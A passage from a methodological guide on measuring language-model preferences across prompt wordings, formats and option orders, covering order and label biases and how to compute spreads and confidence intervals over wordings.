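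People or a model can write the paraphrases. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 language and reasoning tasks in three ways. The first method asked for a rephrasing. The second asked for a description of the task and then for new instructions based on it. The third split this work into three separate requests and added worked examples. An annotator accepted 90% of the paraphrases for one group of tasks and 84% for the other. The second method had the highest acceptance rate in the first group of tasks (96%) and the lowest in the other (81%), so a method's acceptance rate on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict its rate on another.

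A second annotator checked 375 of the paraphrases and agreed with the first on 95% in one group and 92% in the other. Chance alone could produce much of this agreement, since two annotators who each approved 90% of paraphrases at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for the first group and 0.49 for the second.

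Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to check such paraphrases by hand. That may be reasonable for accuracy averaged over about 200 instructions per task, but it is risky for preferences measured with 20 wordings. Suppose the model takes the money in 70% of its answers to each of 18 wordings, but never does so with the other two, which mistakenly change the question. Those two wordings lower the average from 70% to 63%, and the lowest share for any wording from 70% to 0%.

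A model told to preserve a prompt's meaning when rewording it may still change that meaning. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, told Llama 3.3 70B to substitute synonyms while keeping the meaning and any technical terms. In a question about Abraham Maslow, it changed "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Across 23 models, the synonym versions lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for changes in sentence structure. If many questions lost a technical term, part of the 7.7-point drop comes from changes in meaning rather than sensitivity to wording. Synonym substitution can also change the meaning of value questions, for example by replacing "kill" with "murder" or "migrant" with "refugee".

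A researcher should reword both options in a preference question or neither, because rewording only one could favour it. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, which scored multiple-choice answers by the probability a model assigns to their text. Replacing only the correct answers with their most probable paraphrases raised a small model's accuracy on science questions by about 8%, while rewording only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12%.

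The next step is to remove near-duplicates, which give one phrasing extra weight. If four of ten wordings differ only by a comma, that phrasing gets 40% of the weight in the average. Janeiro and colleagues convert each paraphrase to lower case, strip out punctuation and articles, and then delete duplicates. They also delete a paraphrase of one option if it matches a paraphrase of another. Wordings that differ in a content word should stay, because changing even one word can change the results. Mizrahi and colleagues found that replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one version of Flan-T5, an older Google model, by 28% and raised that of a larger version by 46%.

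Finally, the researcher fixes and dates the list before seeing any results. Otherwise, the researcher can too easily find fault with the wordings that gave unwelcome answers. Suppose ten wordings give choice shares of 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60, 60, 65 and 70%, an average of 55%. Dropping the lowest three as "unclear" raises the average to 59%, and the objection to each may sound reasonable.

A pilot run is still worthwhile, as long as it uses questions outside the main study, because it can reveal formats that produce replies a program can't read. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five families of format on four models and seven tasks, with 140,000 replies in all, and found that differences in accuracy were strongly associated with whether a program could read the answers. A researcher who drops a format for this reason should record the omission, because the final set then covers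 a narrower population.

### Defining a space of formats

Formats are easier to list systematically than wordings. Sclar and colleagues did this with a grammar, a set of rules for assembling a prompt from parts. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The user supplies the permitted values for each feature. The published lists include four treatments of capitals, six numbering styles and wrappers such as "(A)" and "[A]". Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so the words stay the same apart from capitals and option labels. Further rules exclude unnatural layouts, such as a line break within a field when the fields share a line.

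A small grammar for a preference question might allow three casings of "Option", three label sets (A/B, 1/2 or I/II), two ways to mark the label (in brackets or followed by a colon), and three separators between the options (a line break, semicolon or comma). That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 formats. Both options in a prompt must have the same format, and the reply instruction must use the matching labels. Sclar and colleagues enforce both rules.

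Their program, FormatSpread, searches such a space for the formats with the highest and lowest accuracy. Testing every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so the program works in small batches. After each batch, it updates its estimates and gives the next batch to a format that looks likely to be the best. It uses half the answers to find the best format and half to find the worst, then calculates the spread as the difference between their accuracies. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, the result was within 1 percentage point of the true spread, while dividing the answers equally among the formats came within 4.

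The models were from 2023 and earlier, and many were highly sensitive to format. With only ten random formats, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, on Llama 2 13B, was 76. Doubling the formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads are therefore comparable only when they come from similar numbers of prompts.

Later studies extended the work to other features and newer models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between worked examples, though most preference prompts contain no such examples. In *Brittlebench*, extra characters around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by up to 21.6 points on average, but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9. Recent large models seem steadier under this kind of change, at least on factual tests. But Romanou and colleagues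 found that a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

Since FormatSpread works with any numerical score, a researcher could use it to search for the formats with the highest and lowest choice shares. The formats it finds do not belong in an average, because they were selected for being extreme. Chance also exaggerates the extremes. If the true choice share is 60% under all 54 formats and each gets 20 answers, the highest observed share will probably be 80% or more and the lowest 40% or less. Asking again with the two extreme formats and using only the new answers removes this exaggeration.

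### Full crossing or random combinations

A full crossing includes every combination of the features. Ten wordings, two option orders and three label sets make 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 prompts per question. At ten answers per prompt, a study of 200 questions needs 120,000 answers. Shen and colleagues limited the number by crossing only three prompt styles with three arrangements of the options, which gave nine versions of each question. They asked each version with six country backgrounds, making 54 prompts per question.

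Each added feature multiplies the number of prompts. Using four separators and three casings would raise 60 prompts to 720. Instead of running all of them, a researcher can draw 60 at random. Each wording then appears about six times and each separator about fifteen times, which is enough to average over both. However, the researcher learns little about any particular combination.

Changing one feature at a time requires even fewer prompts. A standard prompt plus nine more wordings, one more order and two more label sets makes 13 in total. However, the effects of these changes may not add up. Sclar and colleagues found that the effect of one change to a format was a poor guide to the effect of the next. When they made two single changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about 33% of cases, which is what randomly ordering the three accuracies would produce.

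Full crossing, which uses every combination of features, suits a short fixed list, especially if the researcher wants to know whether one feature's effect depends on another. Random combinations suit claims about a large population of prompts. A mixture is often best for preferences. For example, the researcher can randomly draw 30 combinations of wording, label, separator and casing, and ask each in both option orders. This gives 60 prompts per question, with the two orders equally frequent.

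A comparison of several models should use the same set of prompts for all of them. Using one good format throughout does not make the comparison fair. In Sclar and colleagues' tests, a format that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model in only 56 to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

### Why a set tested on facts may not suit opinions

Most research on prompt sensitivity measures accuracy, but a prompt set that proved stable on factual tests may not be stable on opinion questions. Kamal and colleagues gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three factual tests and three sets of opinion questions, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, and changed the prompts in seven ways. Their consistency score is the share of versions of a question that received the most common answer, so 1 means that the answer never changed.

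| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout (separators, spacing, casing) | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Averaged over all seven changes, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions, but the difference varied greatly between changes. With either paraphrases or synonyms, about 6% of answers to factual questions differed from the most common one. On opinion questions, the figure was about 7% for synonyms and 11% for paraphrases. For layout changes, it was 13% on factual questions and 26% on opinion questions. A team that tested its prompts on factual questions and then stopped varying layout would have dropped a feature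 that matters much more for opinions.

The scores for option order are doubtful. A consistency score cannot be lower than the share of versions that the model answers correctly, so 0.485 implies that the models got fewer than half of the reordered factual questions right. Kostić and colleagues tested models from the same four families, and all those with at least 3 billion parameters scored between 57% and 86% on MMLU, one of the three factual tests. Kamal and colleagues do not give model sizes, so very small models could explain the low score. Or they may have compared answers by letter after the options had moved, which would count a model as inconsistent for choosing the same option each time. They describe translating substituted labels back to their original meaning, but for reordered options they mention only keeping track of the correct answer, where there is one. Without option order,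 the averages are 0.910 and 0.863, so the gap shrinks from about 0.06 to 0.05.

The study used temperature 0 and forced choices, so it cannot show how choice shares would change under repeated sampling. It also cannot separate the effect of asking for an opinion from the effect of how close the options are. A model that knows the capital of France gives that answer a much higher probability than any other, but on an opinion question it may give "agree" and "strongly agree" nearly equal probability. A pilot for a preference study should therefore use value questions on which the model's choice is close.

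## Separating a preference from order and label effects

Counterbalancing means presenting each question's options in every order or labelling equally often, so that order or label effects cancel in the average. If a model tends to pick the first of two options, each option benefits from that tendency in half the prompts, so neither gains overall.

However, the balanced average hides the strength of any response bias, which is a pull toward a position, label or answer word regardless of what it stands for. A model that always picks the first option and a model that picks at random both average a 50% choice share for each option, so readers need a second number that measures the bias.

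### Two numbers for each comparison

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, provides simple formulas for both numbers. Choose one option, such as the money in the money-or-car question, and one feature that might favour it, such as being listed first. Let p+ be the share of answers that pick the money when it is listed first, and p− the share when it is listed second. Then

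z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

The stance, z, runs from −1 if the model never takes the money to +1 if it always does. It is the balanced choice share rescaled, so a z of 0.60 corresponds to a share of 80%. The bias, b, is 0 if the order makes no difference and 1 if the model always picks the first option. A negative b means the model leans toward the second.

| p+ | p− | Balanced choice share | z | b | Behaviour |
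|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 | Always picks the first option |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | Splits evenly in both orders |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.30 | Favours the money in both orders, but more when it is first |

Comparing the sizes of z and b shows whether the model's majority choice depends on the order. In the last row, b is smaller than z, so the model usually chooses the money in both orders. If the money's share were 0.75 when listed first and 0.35 when listed second, z would be 0.10 and b would be 0.40. The balanced share of 55% would suggest a slight preference for the money, but the model would usually choose the car when the car is listed first.

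The absolute values of z and b cannot add up to more than 1, because both shares lie between 0 and 1. If b is 0.9, z must be between −0.1 and 0.1, however strongly the model would favour one option without the bias. Counterbalancing keeps the bias from favouring either option, but it cannot recover a preference that the bias has overridden.

### What remained of survey answers after balancing

An early demonstration came from Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. At the time, researchers were giving opinion surveys to language models and reporting which groups of people the models' answers most resembled. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this method on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. They recorded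 the probability each model gave to every answer letter, then repeated this with the answers in different orders.

The researchers measured each model's bias toward the letter "A" as its average probability of answering "A" minus 1/k, the probability expected without bias, where k is the number of options. A model that always answers "A" to four-option questions scores 0.75. Every model had a substantial bias toward "A", and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias persisted when the researchers moved the letter "A" away from first place.

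Base models, which are trained only to predict text, gave nearly equal probability to every answer on every question once the results were averaged over the answer orders. This was true both for sex, which splits the population almost evenly, and for whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Models further trained to follow instructions varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the human data, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

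This undermined earlier claims about whose opinions the models represent, because an even split most resembles the answers of whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, on the same surveys, these groups' answers were closer to an even split than those of other income, ideological and religious groups, so the match probably reflected how divided the groups were rather than what the models had learned about them.

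The census questions ask for personal facts that don't apply to a model, so an even split in its answers isn't a failure to measure a preference. But the link between how closely a model seems to match a group and how evenly that group's answers are split also appeared across about 3,800 questions from American and international opinion surveys. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

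An even split after averaging over answer orders can have two causes. The model may always answer "A", or it may give each answer the same probability in every order. Only a separate measurement of the bias toward "A" can distinguish these cases.

### Separating position from label

Swapping the options in a list labelled A and B moves the money from first place to second and also changes its label from A to B. A large b therefore shows that something other than the content affected the answer, but not whether it was the position or the letter. To separate these two effects, a researcher also has to test both option orders with the labels reversed, so that B is listed before A. The table shows invented results for the four resulting prompts.

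| Position of the money | Label of the money | Share taking the money |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | 95% |
| First | B | 55% |
| Second | A | 75% |
| Second | B | 35% |

The average is 65%, so z is 0.30. The money's share averages 75% when it is first and 55% when it is second, a position bias of 0.20. It averages 85% with the label A and 45% with the label B, a label bias of 0.40. An ordinary swap compares only the top and bottom rows and gives 0.60, the sum of the two biases. If the model instead had a position bias of 0.40 toward the second option, the two biases would cancel and the ordinary swap would show no bias.

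In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) varied position and label independently. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. Each of 180 triplets appeared in 32 prompts, covering every combination of two label types, two label orders, two set orders, "closer" or "farther", and a request for an explanation or for none. After they removed the 5% of prompts on which GPT-4 failed to complete the task, it picked the first option 63% of the time and chose label B over C 74% of the time. With no bias, both figures would be 50%.

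The two biases also affected each other. When Brucks and Toubia replaced the letters with the symbols #, % and *, the label bias almost disappeared, with GPT-4 picking % over * in 54% of cases. But the share of choices that went to the first option rose from 54% with letters to 73% with symbols. Asking for an explanation lowered that share from 68% to 58%. Neutral-looking labels therefore don't replace counterbalancing, because reducing one bias can strengthen another.

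The worst result came from what is probably the most natural prompt, with the labels in the order A, B, C and the question of which set is closer. GPT-4 answered "B" 91.67% of the time. That implies a b of about 0.83, so GPT-4 can have picked the same set in both orders for at most 0.17 of the triplets, or about one in six.

In a follow-up experiment, adding a sentence that told the model the order and labels were random reduced neither bias. Averaging over all combinations removed both, as it must when every set appears equally often in each position and with each label. The design applies to current preference studies, but the percentages may not, because the task was judging similarity rather than stating a preference and the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023.

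### Yes, no and the pull toward agreement

In a yes-or-no question, a model could favor "yes" because of the word itself, because it usually comes first in the instruction, or because it expresses agreement. Huang tested these possibilities separately with 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as ransom, assisted suicide and tyrannicide. The experiment sent 1,353,104 separate requests to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differ mainly in how much the model reasons before answering. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two, which were about veterinary cases.

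The basic comparison reverses the question by changing one word, from "Do you approve?" to "Do you oppose?" A respondent who treats these as opposites and says yes to one should say no to the other. Huang asked both questions with the answers printed as "yes or no" and as "no or yes". In another version, the model answered with a letter, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and Huang also swapped the letters' meanings. That makes eight prompts per dilemma. As a separate check, the models rated how acceptable each course of action was on numerical scales, and Huang converted the ratings to scores from −1 to +1.

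Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a b of −0.91 in the approve-or-oppose comparison, so it answered "no" about 95% of the time across the two opposite questions. In the crossed design, −0.70 of this came from the answer word and −0.21 from its position, so the model favored "no" and whichever word came last. When it answered with A and B instead, the bias toward disagreement disappeared, but the model showed a bias of about 0.40 toward one of the letters.

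When b is −0.91, the average size of z cannot exceed 0.09. The balanced yes-or-no answers would therefore suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost no opinion on any of the dilemmas, but its scores on the numerical scales ranged from −0.95 to +0.67. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because only 736 of the 1,728 blocks of matched prompts had a readable answer to every prompt.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its b in the ordinary comparison was −0.08, which most researchers would consider negligible. But when it answered with letters, it had a pull of +0.42 toward whichever letter meant yes. The published components imply that it answered yes 57% of the time when asked whether it approved of the action and 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed it. If its answers were consistent, these percentages would add up to 100%. The pull was about as strong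 with the labels 1 and 2 or + and −.

Balancing the letters and their order cannot reveal this pull toward agreement, because the model favors agreement whichever letter stands for it. Detecting the pull also requires reversing the question. The reason it was absent from the ordinary yes-or-no answers is less clear. A pull toward the word "no" may have cancelled it, or the pull toward agreement may arise only when the model has to translate its answer into a code.

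Luna's +0.42 bias toward agreement also depends on how the question was reversed. Huang repeated the experiment on three configurations with fully rewritten questions, in which "yes" meant the opposite course of action. Luna's bias toward agreement fell to +0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero, and a bias of −0.29 toward the word "no" appeared in its yes-or-no answers. Reports of a bias should therefore include the exact pair of questions used to measure it.

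### Why a small bias is hard to interpret

Reasoning can change the sources of a bias without changing its total. Luna's ordinary b stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning settings, while its pull toward agreement fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning moved the total 0.70 closer to zero. In GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning raised b from 0.01 to 0.19 at the low setting and 0.11 at the high one. A report also needs to include how much reasoning took place, because the setting doesn't reliably indicate it. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls.

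A small b can also mean that the questions were too easy to reveal a bias because, as shown earlier, a pull matters most when the choice is close. Huang describes this with a formula in which θ is the model's score on the numerical scales, m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the answers change as θ changes:

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

For example, if m and s are both 0.2, b is 0.46 on a dilemma with θ = 0 but only 0.04 on one with θ = 0.8.

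By this analysis, GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash had similarly small biases for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet the answer word barely affected its choices, which is fairly good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small average bias is little evidence of how it would respond to harder choices.

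Huang tested the formula by predicting the biases of Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas. The predicted averages were −0.44 for the answer word and −0.37 for position, and the observed averages were −0.49 and −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and for position, reusing the old average would have worked better. The formula helps explain why a bias is small on a given list of questions, but it isn't accurate enough to correct single answers.

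### Answers in the model's own words

Another way to avoid label and order effects is to drop the answer code. Huang asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, and two judge models from different families recorded which course of action the model chose in each reply. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and never recorded opposite choices. Judges agreed less often in the persuasion study described earlier, perhaps because they had to interpret a whole conversation rather than just recognise one of two courses of action.

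The free-text answers also agreed well with the numerical ratings, with a median correlation across the dilemmas of 0.87 over 21 configurations. They correlated equally well with the balanced z. This is good evidence that the methods measure something in common, but they could still disagree on close cases.

### Indifference or failed measurement

When a model picks "A" in both orders of the options, as GPT-4o did when choosing between $3,000 and a car, Mazeika and colleagues interpret the answers as indifference. They argue that a model with no preference must still answer a forced choice, and that always picking the same letter works as well as picking at random. In a sample of pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

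Their main evidence is that, across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders predict other choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging. This is a good reason to average, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent. A simple bias toward answering "A" would distort the unaveraged answers in the same way, and averaging would improve the predictions just as much.

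GPT-4o consistently chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car. This shows only that it values the car at somewhere between those amounts, so its preference at $3,000 could still be more than slight.

When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a "No preference" answer for comparisons of lives in different countries, it chose that answer every time, as Mazeika and colleagues' reading would predict. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the pull toward "A" is about as strong in base models as in models trained to follow instructions, so at least part of it seems to exist before a model learns how to respond to a forced choice.

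Huang argues against reading the pull toward "no" as neutrality, although a neutral person could reasonably say that they neither approve nor oppose. The models nearly always committed to an action in free text, and the pull weakened when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, both without reasoning, were also close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet their pulls from the answer word were −0.70 and −0.03, respectively.

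These arguments are suggestive but not decisive. At least one of the free-text prompts began "You must decide", which would push even a neutral model to choose an answer. Two indifferent models could also respond differently, one always giving the same answer and the other answering at random. Huang acknowledges that forced yes-or-no answers cannot fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency.

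When a model's choice flips with the order of the options, it is safer by default to treat the measurement as failed than to report the model as indifferent. The flip doesn't support indifference any better than it supports a weak preference hidden by order bias. Indifference becomes more credible if the model also chooses "no preference" when that answer is available.

If one option is a quantity, the researcher can instead vary it in small steps. Suppose the model starts to choose the money over the car at $2,000 when the money is listed first, and at $5,000 when it is listed second. The sum it values as much as the car probably lies between $2,000 and $5,000, and the width of that range shows how much the order matters. The range is more informative than a choice share of 50% at $3,000.

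### Reporting both numbers

A report should give b and its direction for each feature that the researcher balanced. Readers can then recover the shares in both orders, 95% and 65%, from a sentence such as "The model took the money in 80% of answers, with a bias of 0.30 toward the first option." If b is larger in absolute value than z, the report should not name a preferred option, because the model's majority choice changes with the order or label.

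When a report covers many pairs, the average of b can be close to zero because the model leans toward the first option in some pairs and toward the second in others. The average absolute value of b reveals this, but chance alone also makes that average positive. For a model that chooses at random, it is about 0.18 with ten answers in each order, so the report also has to state the number of answers.

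Readers can calculate both the balanced estimate and the bias from a published study if it lists the choice shares for each order separately. If it gives only the pooled share, they can't tell whether 50% means that the model was evenly divided between the options or that it chose by position regardless of their content. Studies should therefore always report the bias alongside the balanced estimate.

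## Computing the spread and a confidence interval

Order balancing gives one choice share for each wording. To report a result over several wordings, a researcher needs to know how much the shares vary between wordings and how precise their average is.

Both calculations use the variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, which has the same units as the numbers themselves. The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have over many repeats of the study. A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate.

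### The variance of an average

Suppose a researcher draws k wordings at random and asks each one r times. Let σ_w² be the variance between the wordings' true choice shares, and s² the average variance of a single answer to a fixed wording. An answer counts as 1 if the model takes the money and 0 if it takes the car, so its variance under a wording with a true share of p is p(1 − p). The variance of the average over all the answers is

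Var(average) = σ_w²/k + s²/(kr)

Raising r reduces only the second term, because each wording shifts all its answers in the same direction. These shifts cancel only if the researcher adds other wordings, some of which shift answers in the opposite direction.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for tests of ability, with test questions in place of wordings. In an example where question difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, but more repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds in total. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures the two kinds of variation separately for models' choices and links them to test–retest and parallel-forms reliability, the terms psychologists use for questionnaires.

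### Eight wordings, worked in full

These invented results come from eight wordings of the money-or-car question. The model answered each wording 50 times, 25 times in each option order.

| Wording | Answers taking the money | Choice share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 of 50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 42 of 50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 39 of 50 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 35 of 50 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 31 of 50 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 27 of 50 | 0.54 |
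| 7 | 20 of 50 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 17 of 50 | 0.34 |

The average share is 0.64. The 400 answers are not independent, because all 50 answers to a wording share that wording's effect. Pooling them as if they were independent would give a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/400) = 0.024 and a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.69.

The alternative is to treat each wording as one observation. The squared distances of the eight shares from 0.64 add up to 0.2888. Dividing by 7, one less than the number of wordings, gives a variance of 0.0413 and a standard deviation of 0.203. Dividing the standard deviation by √8 gives a standard error of 0.072. Eight observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier is 2.36, from Student's t distribution, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 0.64 ± 0.17, or 0.47 to 0.81.

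The pooled interval therefore suggests a clear preference for the money, but the wording-based interval includes an even split. A study that used only the first wording would have reported a share of 0.90 with an interval from 0.82 to 0.98, which excludes the average over the eight wordings.

The standard deviation of 0.203 includes some sampling noise, because each wording's share is an estimate from 50 answers. To remove this noise, the researcher calculates p(1 − p)/49 for each wording and averages the eight results, which gives 0.0040. Subtracting this from the observed variance of 0.0413 leaves 0.0373. The square root, 0.19, estimates the standard deviation between the wordings' true shares. With only five answers per wording, sampling noise would have added about as much variance as the differences between wordings.

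The correction is slightly too large when option order affects the answers. If the shares in the two orders differ by b, the average variance of an answer is p(1 − p) − b²/4, because the researcher fixes how many answers come from each order. For p = 0.80 and b = 0.30, that is 0.1375 instead of 0.16. The subtraction can also give a negative number, which researchers usually replace with zero. A zero means that the study detected no variation between wordings, though some may exist.

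Huang applied a similar correction to the numerical ratings of moral dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to +1, the remaining spread between equivalent forms of a question ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 across the 23 model configurations.

Eight wordings give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the shares are normally distributed, the observed standard deviation of 0.203 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.41.

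### Clustered standard errors

Researchers can also analyse the individual answers with clustered standard errors, which allow for similarity within groups. Miller recommends them for tests in which several questions share a passage of text. With n answers in total, the formula adds up each group's deviations from the overall average before squaring:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups (sum of the group's deviations)² )

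If the answers in a group tend to deviate from the mean in the same direction, their deviations add up and the clustered standard error grows. Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

With each wording as a group, the formula gives 0.067 for the invented data. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval runs from 0.51 to 0.77 and excludes an even split, whereas the earlier interval of 0.47 to 0.81 included it. The intervals differ because the formula does not correct for a small number of groups. Multiplying the result by √(k/(k − 1)) and using 2.36 instead of 1.96 reproduces the earlier interval. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library that implements such methods for model evaluations, saves programming, but anyone with few wordings should check which correction it applies.

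### How to spend 400 calls

The estimated variances also show what another design would have achieved with the same number of answers.

| Wordings | Answers per wording | Expected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.072 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.053 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.038 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.026 |

Making 4,000 calls with the original eight wordings would lower the standard error only from 0.072 to 0.069. Doubling the number of wordings without adding calls would lower it to 0.053.

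The last row is rarely practical, because someone has to write and review 200 wordings. If adding a wording costs as much as C calls, the most efficient number of answers per wording is about √(C × s²/σ_w²). With s² = 0.198 and σ_w² = 0.0373 from the invented data and C = 100, that is about 23. A balanced design needs at least two answers per wording, one in each order, but two answers give little information about any single wording.

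Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same trade-off on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that contains many variants of each question template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. Confidence intervals computed as if the problems were independent were about equally wide in both cases, so the proportion that contained the target score fell from 99% to 51%.

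Qiu predicts such losses with the design effect, a formula from survey sampling. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per group and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the invented data, m is 50 and ρ is 0.158, so the design effect is 8.76. The 400 answers therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 46 answers that each come from a different wording.

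Lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise can make the average less precise. Miller shows that doing so may turn variation between repeats of a question into variation between questions, which more repeats cannot reduce. At temperature 0, if option order had no effect, the model in the example would always take the money under the first six wordings and never under the last two. The average would rise from 0.64 to 0.75, and the standard error from 0.072 to 0.16.

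When a model answers without reasoning first, the researcher may be able to read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling answers. This removes the sampling term without changing the model's behaviour. With eight wordings, it only lowers the standard error to 0.068, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the wordings.

### Choosing the number of wordings

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for deciding how many prompts are enough. It defines an evaluation as reliable if, with probability above 1 − δ, its mean and variance are both within ε of their values over all meaning-preserving prompts. The paper suggests ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. The researcher first runs a reference model on a large number of prompts, N, and treats the resulting mean and variance as the true values. The researcher then draws many smaller subsets of those prompts to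 find how large a subset must be to stay within the margin ε.

Lior and colleagues used N = 100 and found that the required N depended on both the model and the test. The N required for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was a safe upper limit for Llama 3.3 70B, so researchers could do the preliminary work on a cheaper model. This may not hold for preferences. A pilot on the model under study is safer because models often react differently to the same prompt change.

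The recipe is also limited when the spread is large. The number of prompts it gives can never exceed 100, because a subset of all 100 prompts matches the reference result exactly. If shares vary as much as those in the invented data, a researcher would need about 1,100 wordings, with 50 answers each, to have a 90% probability of getting an average within 0.01 of the true average. A margin of 0.05 is more realistic for a single preference and would require about 45 wordings.

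The margin can be smaller for an average over many questions if each question has its own rewordings, because much of the variation between versions can then cancel across questions. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary analysis, follows *ReliableEval* and uses up to ten versions of each of 222 questions. If a preference study instead uses the same eight templates for every pair, adding more pairs does not average out a shift that a template causes in all of them.

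### Which wordings the interval describes

A confidence interval can describe the wordings the researcher used, the average over a population of wordings, or the result under a new wording. These intervals differ greatly for the same data.

| What the interval describes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The average over these eight wordings | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| The average over all such wordings | 0.47 to 0.81 |
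| The choice share under the next wording | 0.16 to 0.95 |

If the estimate is meant to cover only these eight wordings, the only uncertainty is sampling noise. The first term of the variance formula disappears, and the standard error is √(0.198/400) = 0.022. The pooled interval of 0.59 to 0.69 is therefore nearly right for these eight wordings, but wrong as a claim about wordings in general.

The interval for the average over all such wordings requires the tested wordings to be a random draw from a defined population. If that population is small, the first term shrinks. Qiu accounts for this by multiplying the term by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of sources drawn and T is the number that exist. If the eight prompts were a random draw from a grammar with 54 formats, the standard error would fall from 0.072 to 0.067. If the researcher ran all 54, only sampling noise would remain.

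A reader who plans to ask the question in different words needs the interval for the next wording. It combines the variance between wordings with the uncertainty of the average: √(0.0373 + 0.0052) = 0.206. Multiplying by 2.36 gives 0.64 ± 0.49, or 0.15 to 1.13. A choice share cannot exceed 1, so the interval in the table is computed on a different scale, described below.

Testing more wordings can narrow the confidence interval for the average share as far as the budget allows, but it can't do the same for the interval that predicts the share from a new wording. With thousands of wordings, a report could give the average as 0.64 with hardly any error, even though individual wordings still gave shares anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

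None of these intervals covers a change of elicitation method, which would add another term to the variance.

### Shares near 0 or 1, and small numbers of wordings

The usual confidence interval for a share relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these intervals are usually far too narrow for model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

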